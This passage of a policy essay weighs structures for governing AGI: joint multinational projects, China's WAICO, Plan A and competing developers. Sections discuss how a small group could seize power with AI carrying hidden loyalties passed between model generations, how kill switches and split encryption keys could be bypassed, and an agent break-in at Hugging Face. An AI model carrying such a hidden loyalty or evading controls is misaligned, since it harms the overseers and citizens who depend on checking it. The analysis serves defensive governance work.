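The table applies the same method to cases where some members are authoritarian from the start. It assumes five equal members and a 10% independent risk for each democracy.

| Members at the start | Chance that authoritarian members can pass decisions by simple majority | Chance if decisions need four of the five votes |
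|---|---|---|
| Five democracies | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Four democracies, one authoritarian state | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Three democracies, two authoritarian states | 27.1% | 2.8% |

Requiring four votes reduces the risk a lot, but it lets any two members block a decision. In the last row, the two authoritarian states could do so from the first day.

These figures also assume that authoritarian governments want the same thing. A Chinese leader would have strong reason to stop an American president from taking over the project, and might try harder than the leaders of Canada or Germany would. Admitting China could therefore make it less likely that one country would rule the others. The table is a better guide to the risk that governments would agree to let each other use AGI against their own citizens, since every authoritarian member would gain from that agreement.

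### China's own organisation

China has started its own international AI organisation without waiting for an invitation to join a Western one. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August. They include Russia, Iran and Belarus, as well as democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, and together have about 40% of the world's population. By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

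WAICO is not a joint AGI project, because its members do not have to stop building their own AI or put their chips under joint control. It deals only with civilian AI, and its functions include training people, matching suppliers with users, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source work (Magliveras, 2026). It could widen access to AI, but Chinese companies would still control China's strongest models, as would the Chinese government if it chose to step in.

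WAICO's voting rules are more equal than those MacAskill proposes. Every member sits on its council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 countries ratified and only the minimum of 26 attended and voted, 18 votes could pass a decision over China's objection.

China can be generous with votes because WAICO would not control China's most advanced AI. China will also host the headquarters, and Magliveras writes that it devised the project and has so far carried it out alone. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will simply adopt Chinese standards. A country that relied on Chinese models and data centres might be reluctant to vote against China, even though the rules would let it.

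## Could a small group seize the project, and would multinational staff stop it?

Voting rules can restrain the governments in a joint project, but a director, a president or a few engineers might take control of its AI without winning a vote. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They expect the main threat to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

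### Three risk factors

Leaders could make AI openly loyal to themselves. A head of state who replaced soldiers and officials with AI that put his commands first would no longer have to worry that people would refuse his orders. He might not have to hide the AI's loyalty, because he already commands the armed forces and could argue that military AI ought to obey him. It is also hard to specify what the AI should do if a president and a court disagree about the law.

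AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about senior people inside an AI project. Once AI does most of the work of building its successors, one compromised generation could pass its hidden loyalty on to the next. Audits might catch this. Davidson's group cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

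Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They could use it for planning, persuasion and hacking even if the army and the government used no AI. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, since auditors would have to work with weaker AI.

| Risk factor | Joint project | National winner | Competing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Other members would object to AI that obeyed one country's leader. They might accept AI that obeyed whichever government was using it. | The head of the company or country could press for it, and no foreign government would have a vote. | Each company's head could try it, and a president could demand it from every supplier. |
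| Secret loyalty | Inspectors from several countries could look for one, but several countries could also try to insert one. | Few outsiders would know enough to find one. | Rivals could test each other's AI and use their own to monitor it. More companies would have a chance to insert one. |
| Exclusive access | The project's leaders would have it unless they shared the best AI with members. | The winner would have it. | Nobody would have it unless one developer secretly pulled far ahead. |

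Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk of coups is a reason not to centralise AI development. A single project would have fewer outside experts to check its AI for secret loyalties, and the AI itself might be too compromised to do the checking. The government and the army would also depend on a single supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect every system they used. The three would accept centralising only if necessary to reduce other risks, and would then want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

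A joint project would therefore have the single developer they warn against and the foreign oversight they recommend. The oversight would help most against a president who openly demanded loyal AI, because eight other governments would have a reason to refuse. It would help less against an AI with a secret loyalty. If the inspectors from all nine governments relied on the project's AI to do the checking, they would find no more than one government's inspectors would. The members would need their own auditors with full access to the code and training data, though outsiders could do some of this work if the training records were public.

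### Why coups need cooperation

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh, a political scientist, thinks a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him as saying that in such a game "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, and soldiers find it hard to tell which side will win, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that nearly everyone already supports them, often by seizing the main radio station.

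A made-up example shows how this can make unwilling people cooperate. Suppose an officer would lose 10 points if he ended up on the losing side, and 2 points from guilt if he joined a coup. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he expects to lose 2 + 10(1 − p) points by joining and 10p points by resisting, so he will join if p is above 60%. Even if every officer in the army would prefer that there was no coup, they might all join one because each expects the others to.

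The same reasoning helps explain why coups are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a plotter would struggle to persuade anyone that a coup would work.

Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, and that choice wouldn't depend on guesses about which side the others were on. If the developers had trained the model well, every copy would refuse to help with a coup, but any gap in its training would affect every copy too.

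### What mixed nationality would add

Suppose a German engineer at an American data centre faces the officer's choice. If she resisted a coup and it succeeded, she might be able to go home, so she would lose only 4 points instead of 10. She would then join only if she thought the coup was at least 86% likely to succeed. Her American colleagues, who would have to rely on their courts and Congress for protection, might also find it easier to refuse if they expected her to refuse.

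A multinational staff would also have no single chain of command. An American president could give orders to American soldiers and threaten American engineers with prison, but would have much less power over Japanese engineers. If they noticed something wrong, their government might know within hours. Plotters would have to deceive or silence people from several countries, any of whom could alert a government with its own army and chips.

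How well multinational staff could guard against a seizure of the project would depend on their jobs. Those who could reach the AI's weights, change its training, read the records of how people used it, or control the data centres would matter most, while those in accounting could do little. Forethought recommends giving different stages of development to different teams, so that nobody acting alone can insert a secret loyalty into the AI. A joint project could also draw those teams from different countries.

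But a multinational staff would also bring risks. Resisting a coup takes coordination, as staging one does, and engineers who suspected each other of spying might not share their worries about a coup. A government could also order its citizens on the project to steal the model weights or make the AI secretly loyal to that government.

The Manhattan Project's foreign staff did not restrain it. Its British mission included Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy, and Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, but the work continued without him. Other scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, but could not prevent it. The four physicists who advised the government's Interim Committee had no vote, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Britain had more formal power, because under the Quebec Agreement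 of 1943 neither it nor the United States could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945.

### Ships, missiles and aircraft

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force for NATO, with about 25 ships carrying eight nuclear missiles each. Every ship would have a mixed-nationality crew, so no country could easily take its ships back. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* described the alternative, a force of British bombers and American submarines with national crews. Either country could withdraw its own forces whenever it thought its supreme national interests required doing so.

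President Kennedy wanted to test mixed-nationality crews and show that the United States was still interested in them, according to Bundy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (1963). From June 1964 to the end of 1965, the American destroyer USS Claude V. Ricketts sailed with men from seven countries. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* describes a typical watch with an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch deputy and a German at the helm. The captain handled disciplinary cases with the senior officer from the sailor's own country. Afterwards, the navy secretary, Paul Nitze, said that men of different nations had shown they could run a complex ship smoothly.

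The trial did not test whether they could stop an American captain from misusing the ship. The captain, his deputy and about half the crew were American, which seems to conflict with the official policy that no country should provide more than 40% of any department.

Mixed crews also did not settle who could fire the missiles. An early plan would have given every partner a veto, according to Time's *World Multibafflement*. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* describes a later plan in which the United States would keep its veto at first and some kind of executive body would eventually take control. NATO never built the fleet.

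Dual-key missiles divided control more directly. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer held the key to launch each missile and an American officer held the key to arm its warhead, so neither country could carry out a nuclear strike with it alone. But some American weapons in Europe had much weaker protection. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs. In one case, the main safeguard was a lone American sentry. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in NATO.

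NATO's AWACS radar aircraft show how much power a country can gain by supplying staff. In early 2003 four of the 17 aircraft were patrolling over Turkey, and about a third of their crew members were German. DW's *Germany to End AWACS Missions If Turkey Enters War* (2003) reported that Germany's foreign minister threatened to end German support if Turkey joined the war in Iraq. An opposition party then asked the Federal Constitutional Court (2003) to make the government seek parliament's approval for the flights. The government replied that the aircraft could no longer do their job if parliament refused and the Germans had to leave.

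Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the flights continue. Five years later, it ruled in *Deployment of German soldiers in AWACS aircraft over Turkey* (2008) that the government should have asked parliament.

In March 2011, Germany withdrew 60 to 70 airmen from AWACS aircraft over the Mediterranean to avoid being drawn into the war in Libya, according to the Atlantic Council's *Germany withdraws its forces in the Mediterranean from NATO command*. Three days after Germany announced the withdrawal, its parliament voted by 407 to 113 to send 300 soldiers for AWACS flights over Afghanistan. That freed other countries' crews to help over Libya, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011), and NATO's campaign went ahead. Withdrawing staff is therefore a strong threat only if nobody can replace them. An AGI project might be able to replace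 its engineers with AI much faster than NATO could find new airmen.

### Whose orders would the staff take?

The German airmen had power over the AWACS flights because they took orders from Berlin. By contrast, UN staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" under Article 100 of the Charter, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

Governments have often broken that promise. Soviet officials at the UN routinely took orders from Moscow. The most senior of them, Arkady Shevchenko, also spied for the CIA before he defected to the United States in 1978. In 1953 the US government began investigating the loyalty of Americans on the UN's staff.

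Under a strict version of the UN's rule, an AGI project's staff could not speak to their governments, even to warn them about a coup. But staff who obeyed their governments might help one of them carry out a coup. The treaty could instead forbid staff from taking instructions from their governments but let any employee report misconduct to all the founding governments at once. One government would then find it hard to bury a true report, and the others could question a false one.

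### Kill switches and divided keys

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought includes two technical safeguards that are not in his draft treaty. They are meant to guard against the United States taking over the data centres after creating AGI. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

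One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which Forethought mentions in a footnote. Dividing the encryption key, which is just a large number, is simpler than dividing the enormous file of weights. Suppose the project wants any two people to be able to recover the key. It draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each person a different point on the line. Two people can use their points to draw the line and find the key, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

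Requiring six people takes a curve with more bends:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and the project chooses the other five coefficients at random. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any six founders can combine their numbers to calculate s. Five founders learn nothing about s if the project uses the standard version of the method, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.

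Each founder's number is equally useful, so New Zealand would have as much power over the lock as the United States, despite having far fewer votes. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States. Any four founders could keep the model locked.

A kill switch would give each founder even more power, but it could also cause accidents. Suppose each of the nine leaders had an independent 2% chance per year of using it wrongly, because of a mistake, a hack or blackmail. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring two leaders to act would reduce this to about 1.3%. But then a founder who discovered a coup would have to convince another founder in time.

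MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept the kill switches. He credits Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That version could be much weaker. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their shares in the project, the eight smaller founders would together own about 22%. Even if they destroyed all of theirs, the United States would keep the other 78%.

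### If the host has the building and the model is running

American soldiers could surround one of the project's data centres in the United States while engineers disconnected the kill switch, perhaps before the other founders knew anything was wrong. A more robust switch would use chips that stopped working unless six founders regularly renewed their permission. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US government to develop controls built into AI chips to verify treaties, and similar technology might make such a switch possible. However, whoever held the chips could try to disable the controls, and they might have the world's best AI to help them.

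Encryption mainly protects a model in storage. Chips need a usable copy of the weights to run the model, so an unlocked copy would nearly always exist somewhere while the project was working. If the United States seized a data centre holding one, it might not need the other founders' parts of the key.

Dividing the key could still help, because it would protect any newer model the founders had not yet agreed to unlock. The other founders could also unlock the seized model without American help and run it in their own data centres, as long as they had an up-to-date copy. The United States would then have a rival instead of a monopoly, although the rival might struggle without the American contractor.

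If these safeguards failed, the other members would have to consider using force. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes responses ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. The threat of force might deter a coup, but carrying it out could start a war between member countries.

### If AI has replaced the staff

By the time the project's AI was powerful enough to be worth seizing, it might also have replaced most of the staff. Suppose a coup would need 200 people to keep quiet, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reported it would be less than 2%. If AI had replaced all but five of them, that chance would be about 90%, even if those five came from five different countries.

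Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that people keep some control over AI development even after AI could do all of the work. A treaty could require this, for example by reserving 100 posts in training, security and monitoring for people from at least five countries. Those people would slow the project down, but a joint project with no close competitor could accept the delay, and so keep the safeguard, more easily than a company in a race. The staff would also need AI they could trust to help them understand what the project's AI was doing. Otherwise they might approve its work without noticing a coup.

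AI could take over part of the staff's role as a check. Forethought suggests training it to refuse to help with a coup and to alert independent people if someone asks. In a joint project, it could alert all nine governments at once. A careful plotter would therefore try to change the AI's training first, so the project would most need people from different countries on the team that controlled the training.

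## Would several competing projects keep power spread out?

When several projects compete, customers can leave a developer that charges too much, weakens its AI's answers or trains its AI to favour the developer, as long as another AI is about as good. Competitors can also expose each other's misconduct, as Hadshar and Davidson argue. If one developer tried to use its AI to seize power, others would have AI strong enough to help them resist.

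Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens cannot opt out of public services the way businesses can change suppliers. If a tax office relies on one company's AI, taxpayers have to deal with that AI whether they trust the company or not.

Customers can also use competition to punish good behaviour, because companies with rivals have less bargaining power, and the most powerful customers are governments. When Anthropic kept its limits on military use, the US Defense Department could exclude the company partly because the department had other suppliers. A monopolist could have refused the department's demands more safely.

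### How competition can fail

Competitors can agree not to compete. In a standard economic model of a cartel, n companies split a monopoly's profits equally. Any of them could cheat and take the whole profit for one year, but competition would then wipe out everyone's profits. If each company values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That is about 0.67 for three companies and 0.92 for twelve, so a dozen would find it much harder to collude. AGI could make collusion harder still, because a company that cheated might win permanently, though that would leave one company with everything.

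A small group could also rule if there is no single winner. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worries about an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". They might not need a formal agreement, since each could use AI to control their own workers or citizens and leave the others alone. Splitting power equally among 15 people would be much better than one person holding it all, but it would still exclude almost all of the world's 8 billion people.

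One government can have power over all the rival projects in its country, as the US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 showed. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest scenario expects the government to go further and take over the companies. The reader argues that presidential candidates would compete to offer the simplest answer to an unpopular industry, and that a takeover would beat any more complicated proposal.

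Finally, one competitor could pull away from the rest. Companies' leads have lasted only months so far. But Kokotajlo thinks a country whose companies got superintelligence first would have a pressing reason to destroy its competitors, since they would catch up if it waited.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as an alternative to racing. The plan also differs from a joint laboratory because it would keep many developers and make them follow common rules. Most of it is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

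Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records show where many others went, so the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find about 98.5% of them. All these chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

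Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train and sell AI, but its capability must stay below a limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at the level of the best human experts and use AI of that level to work on alignment. They can extend the pause if alignment remains unsolved. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator.

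Developers also have to publish their research, including how they design and train their models. This requirement doesn't cover customers' conversations with the AI, and the model weights stay secret. The AI Futures Project says in a comment under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that outsiders would see nearly all the training code but only some of the training data, and would have to rely on AI auditors to check the rest.

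### How Plan A is meant to spread power

Kokotajlo thinks slower progress and published research would let other companies and countries catch up, because they could copy the leaders' methods and the leaders could not use AI to race ahead again. In the story, dozens of companies reach the frontier. The United States keeps more computing power than China, but its share of the world total falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. Over the same period, China's share rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. If the rest of the world is counted as a single holder, the effective number of holders rises from about 1.5 to 2.7.

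Kokotajlo also wants publication to reveal secret loyalties, and compares it to listing the ingredients on food. If someone found that Anthropic's Claude favoured Anthropic, experts could study its training and judge whether the company had done this deliberately. They could also look for a secret order to make AI loyal to the president, which a government inspector might be unable or unwilling to report. If full publication were politically impossible, Kokotajlo would accept independent auditors, though the public would then have to trust them.

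Under Plan A, ordinary people would also receive a share of the wealth. In the story, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Governments allow the stock of chips and robots to double at most once a year, and the proceeds of this scheme pay for a "citizens' dividend". Kokotajlo expects the dividend to spread economic power more widely than unrestricted growth would. But people living on a government payment would have much less leverage than workers who can strike. Elsewhere in the interview, he warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need.

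The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He also doubts that publication would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. "We're not saying that power will be less concentrated than it is today," he told 80,000 Hours, only that it would be less concentrated than under the other plans his group considered. He would like to find a plan that made power less concentrated than it is now.

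### Would the deal give two governments too much power?

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan underestimates the danger from states. He thinks states have caused more of the horrors of the past than companies have. The plan would give governments taps on data centre networks and a way to shut down most of the computing used for training. He argues that the inspections would detect countries that broke the deal but would do little to prevent officials from abusing it. He thinks moving power from companies to governments does not solve the problem.

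The AI Futures Project replies that the president can already take control of a company through the Defense Production Act, or cut off its revenue with export controls. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can see now. A reader objected that the government would lose political support by using the president's powers and might lose in court. Anthropic's victory in the California court supports this objection. A company could find it harder to challenge inspections that applied to everyone.

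The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to cut AI companies' profits dramatically, so Krier's employer would lose money under it. That is a reason to read his economic objections carefully, but it doesn't weaken his point about states. In the discussion that followed, the AI Futures Project conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this would be a real drawback if governments handled it badly.

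The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, whose criticism the AI Futures Project called constructive, likes the proposal to publish how developers train AI but considers the plan incomplete, because it covers in detail how governments would monitor each other's chips but barely covers how they would decide what to allow. In one scene, nations judge a training method by majority vote, weighted by bargaining power. 1a3orn thinks this would amount to two leaders threatening each other, and that any voting rule that suited either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

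One Plan A author replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions. But this is a serious gap in a plan meant to spread power. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Under Plan A, Germany might have its own frontier company, which it could not have in MacAskill's joint project, but it would have less formal say over the rules.

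Enforcement could give the two governments power over everyone else as well as over each other. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes ways of stopping AI by whom they hurt. A government that can cut off its opponents while sparing itself is more dangerous than one that can only trigger a shutdown for everyone. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Buterin thinks the plan's mutual threats are closer to the second kind. Joint control of new chips looks more like the first, because two governments that decided who could buy chips could refuse them to a company or country they both disliked.

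They could also watch how people use AI. 1a3orn points out that the plan limits how much computing can run AI privately, meaning without the company keeping what users write. It would eventually allow the equivalent of 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips to run with no privacy guarantee, but only 100,000 with a full guarantee and 100 million with a weaker one, so about 0.1% of the computing would offer any guarantee. People could not avoid this by running an advanced model on their own machines, because the plan would ban new advanced models with open weights. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse after a race, and that the plan would still work fairly well with open weights and much more private use. Allowing both would answer much of the objection but somewhat weaken protection against terrorists.

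Governments could regulate AI chips without monitoring personal devices. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world, too many for anyone to assemble secretly.

Power could be balanced between countries and still be concentrated within them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan ignores how AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. If China's companies caught up with America's, there would be more frontier developers, but the Chinese government could still control all the ones in China.

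### What if one competitor broke the deal?

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that Plan A would make a new race much faster. The deal slows software progress but lets the world's stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

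At those speeds, being close behind the leader would offer little protection. If capability would have doubled every four weeks without the extra chips, an explosion 25 times faster would double it about every 27 hours. A rival one week behind would then face an opponent 76 times as capable. The plan would also have brought many developers to the frontier, so more of them could start an explosion. Any developer that suspected another of cheating would be tempted to cheat first. Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the plan's main threat, which is to destroy a cheater's data centres and lose its own in return.

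He also expects the deal to strengthen China by giving it more chips and access to American methods. If the deal collapsed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, and he thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. This risk of sharing capability with an authoritarian country has to be weighed against the risk that an American winner would become a dictatorship too.

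Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall. He thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. But he leans towards starting the other way round, by stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but would find it very hard to give up chips their economies already depended on. However, better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and AI that improves through software may be harder to align.

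### A competitor built by middle powers

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a joint project that would add a competitor rather than create a monopoly. Middle-sized economies would pool their computing, researchers and data to build their own frontier AI, without asking anyone else to stop.

The joint project's internal rules would matter less than a monopoly's, since a member that was treated badly could still buy American or Chinese AI. That is fortunate, because Abecassis and colleagues leave many of the rules to the founders. Their proposal would give managers enough independence to act quickly, under government supervision. They also expect members with different interests to struggle to agree on withholding AI from everyone else.

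The main doubt is whether the project could keep up. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. It also relies on Europe having five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. By November 2026 the EU was planning seven for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team". At the blueprint's prices, that budget would more than pay for the leading cluster of 2028.

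The blueprint forecast that US companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). The EU's whole budget for gigafactories would cover less than three weeks of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the companies' spending goes to serving customers or has nothing to do with AI, and a project that only trained models would need much less.

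The projected training costs may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues extended past trends to estimate that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.15 billion, but they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion by then. If the 2028 cluster also cost five times as much as they projected, the EU's €30 billion would pay for about a third of it.

In October 2025, the largest clusters that Epoch AI counted held the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. If the other G7 countries pooled their chips, the effective number of holders would be about 1.6. Adding 500,000 gigafactory chips, each counted as one H100, would raise that number to 2.3 if nobody else bought any. If the United States and China tripled their computing in the meantime, the number would reach only 1.8. The project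 could therefore spread power noticeably, but its members would have to keep spending to preserve the gain.

Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods would make up for some of the missing chips. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those 87 may already work for American companies and would have to be willing to leave. The project would also depend on American chips at first, so a US president could slow it by blocking exports. If the Netherlands were a member, it could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in response.

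### Plural AI and dangerous misuse

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more general case for having many powerful AIs. He contrasts a "singleton", one supremely powerful AI built by whoever got there first, with a plural world in which almost everyone has access to strong AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world. But he thinks some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore thinks anyone who wants a singleton should have to provide extremely strong evidence.

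Naam's history is a good reason to distrust a monopoly, including one run by several governments. But his two futures leave out many options, such as Plan A, which would have many AIs and strict rules. He rejects that too, as "a recipe for authoritarianism". Mowshowitz objects that Naam compares Plan A with a world where AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a very fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI with plausibly antisocial aims. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has made loss of control less hypothetical, but it is not evidence of a fast takeoff.

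Misuse is a harder problem for him. One of Naam's readers asked people to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Rivalry can restrain a company that fears losing customers or a government that fears retaliation, but a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic may fear neither. Other people's AI would have to detect the attack or limit the damage, and Kokotajlo thinks attackers may have the advantage with biological weapons. If there are many developers, a terrorist also needs to find only one with weak safeguards.

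Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* says that open weights prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing than training a new model from published methods. Plan A would therefore publish the methods and keep the weights secret, while governments invested in defences against attacks. This would let well-funded competitors catch up without giving every user a model whose safeguards they could remove. But users would still depend on a company for access, and on the government that licensed its chips.

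## Which arrangement is easiest to undo?

Governments that choose an arrangement for AGI will have to guess how that arrangement will work, and they may later want to undo it. They could change who decides, as Intelsat's members did when they ended the American majority. They could break up the project or leave it. Or they could try to restore the rough balance of capability that existed before among countries and companies.

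Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and in January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal. The other members could not take back the plutonium and expertise North Korea had built up as a member, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

### Changing or leaving a joint project

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States or any four founders could block a change to the joint project's rules, so mistakes would be as hard to change as good rules. For example, MacAskill wants to fix each country's share of the votes because a country could otherwise gain votes after AGI by rapidly multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. He admits in his note for Forethought that fixed shares could become very disproportionate. The countries that benefited could then refuse to correct them.

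Leaving the joint project would be awkward, since the draft treaty written for Forethought has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave such a treaty only if the other members agree, or if the treaty's nature or its founders' intentions imply a right to leave, in which case the country must give 12 months' notice. If the capability of the project's AI doubled every four weeks, it would increase about 8,000-fold during the notice period.

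A government could ignore the law and leave, but the project would still own the models. The country would also lose its right as a member to buy the most advanced chips, and if it trained a frontier model without permission, it would be shut out of AI-related trade. For every member except the United States, leaving would be useful only while that member could still get comparable AI elsewhere.

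The treaty could instead promise a departing member a copy of the current model and control of the chips on its territory. That would make the threat to leave believable. It would also let a member that had become a dictatorship leave with the world's best AI.

### A treaty with an end date

MacAskill mainly tries to avoid permanent mistakes by making the whole treaty temporary, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. He argues that people are bad at designing a world government for a world with AGI, and would do better with more time to think and AGI's help. But that help would come from the project's own AI, so the interim board would have some control over the advice about its own replacement.

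The date could also come too late, because a project might become dominant well before its AI met MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI. The draft does not specify who would appoint the expert committee that might have to decide when AGI had arrived. Declaring AGI is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could perhaps delay the start of the five-year clock by itself. Even if capability doubled only once every 24 weeks, it would grow about 1,800-fold during those five years.

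More seriously, the draft does not specify what happens if the members fail to agree in time. If the interim rules continued, anyone who liked them could stall. Intelsat's founders hoped to have permanent rules in force by January 1970 but kept the interim ones until February 1973.

A different default would give the members more reason to negotiate. For instance, the project might have to stop training new models at the deadline and give every founder a copy of its latest one. The United States would then lose its monopoly if it stalled. However, a founder that expected to do well in a new race might want the talks to fail, so the members would also need to agree on what each could do with its copy.

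### How AGI could make an institution permanent

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Human institutions change because people reinterpret the rules and eventually die, leaving successors who want different things. Software does not have to age, and an exact copy of an AI has the same goals as the original.

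Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work for a constitution. The founders would give an AGI the power to enforce the constitution and store copies of its weights in several places. Other AIs might change as they learned, so the institution would reload the original AGI from time to time to check that they still followed the constitution.

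Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose an institution kept ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and replaced the damaged ones every year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰.

Deliberate attack is a much bigger threat. An institution with a 1% chance of being overthrown each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

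Permanent rule therefore requires more than good storage:

- Developers must know how to give AI particular goals and check that it has kept them.
- AI must be able to do the institution's work, including its defence, without relying on people who might rebel.
- No outsider can be strong enough to overthrow the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could be true if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.
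- The institution must never decide to change its own goals.

A joint project would come closer to the third condition than a national lab that won the race, because more of those powers would be part of it from the start. Competing projects would be furthest from it, since each would have rivals able to resist it.

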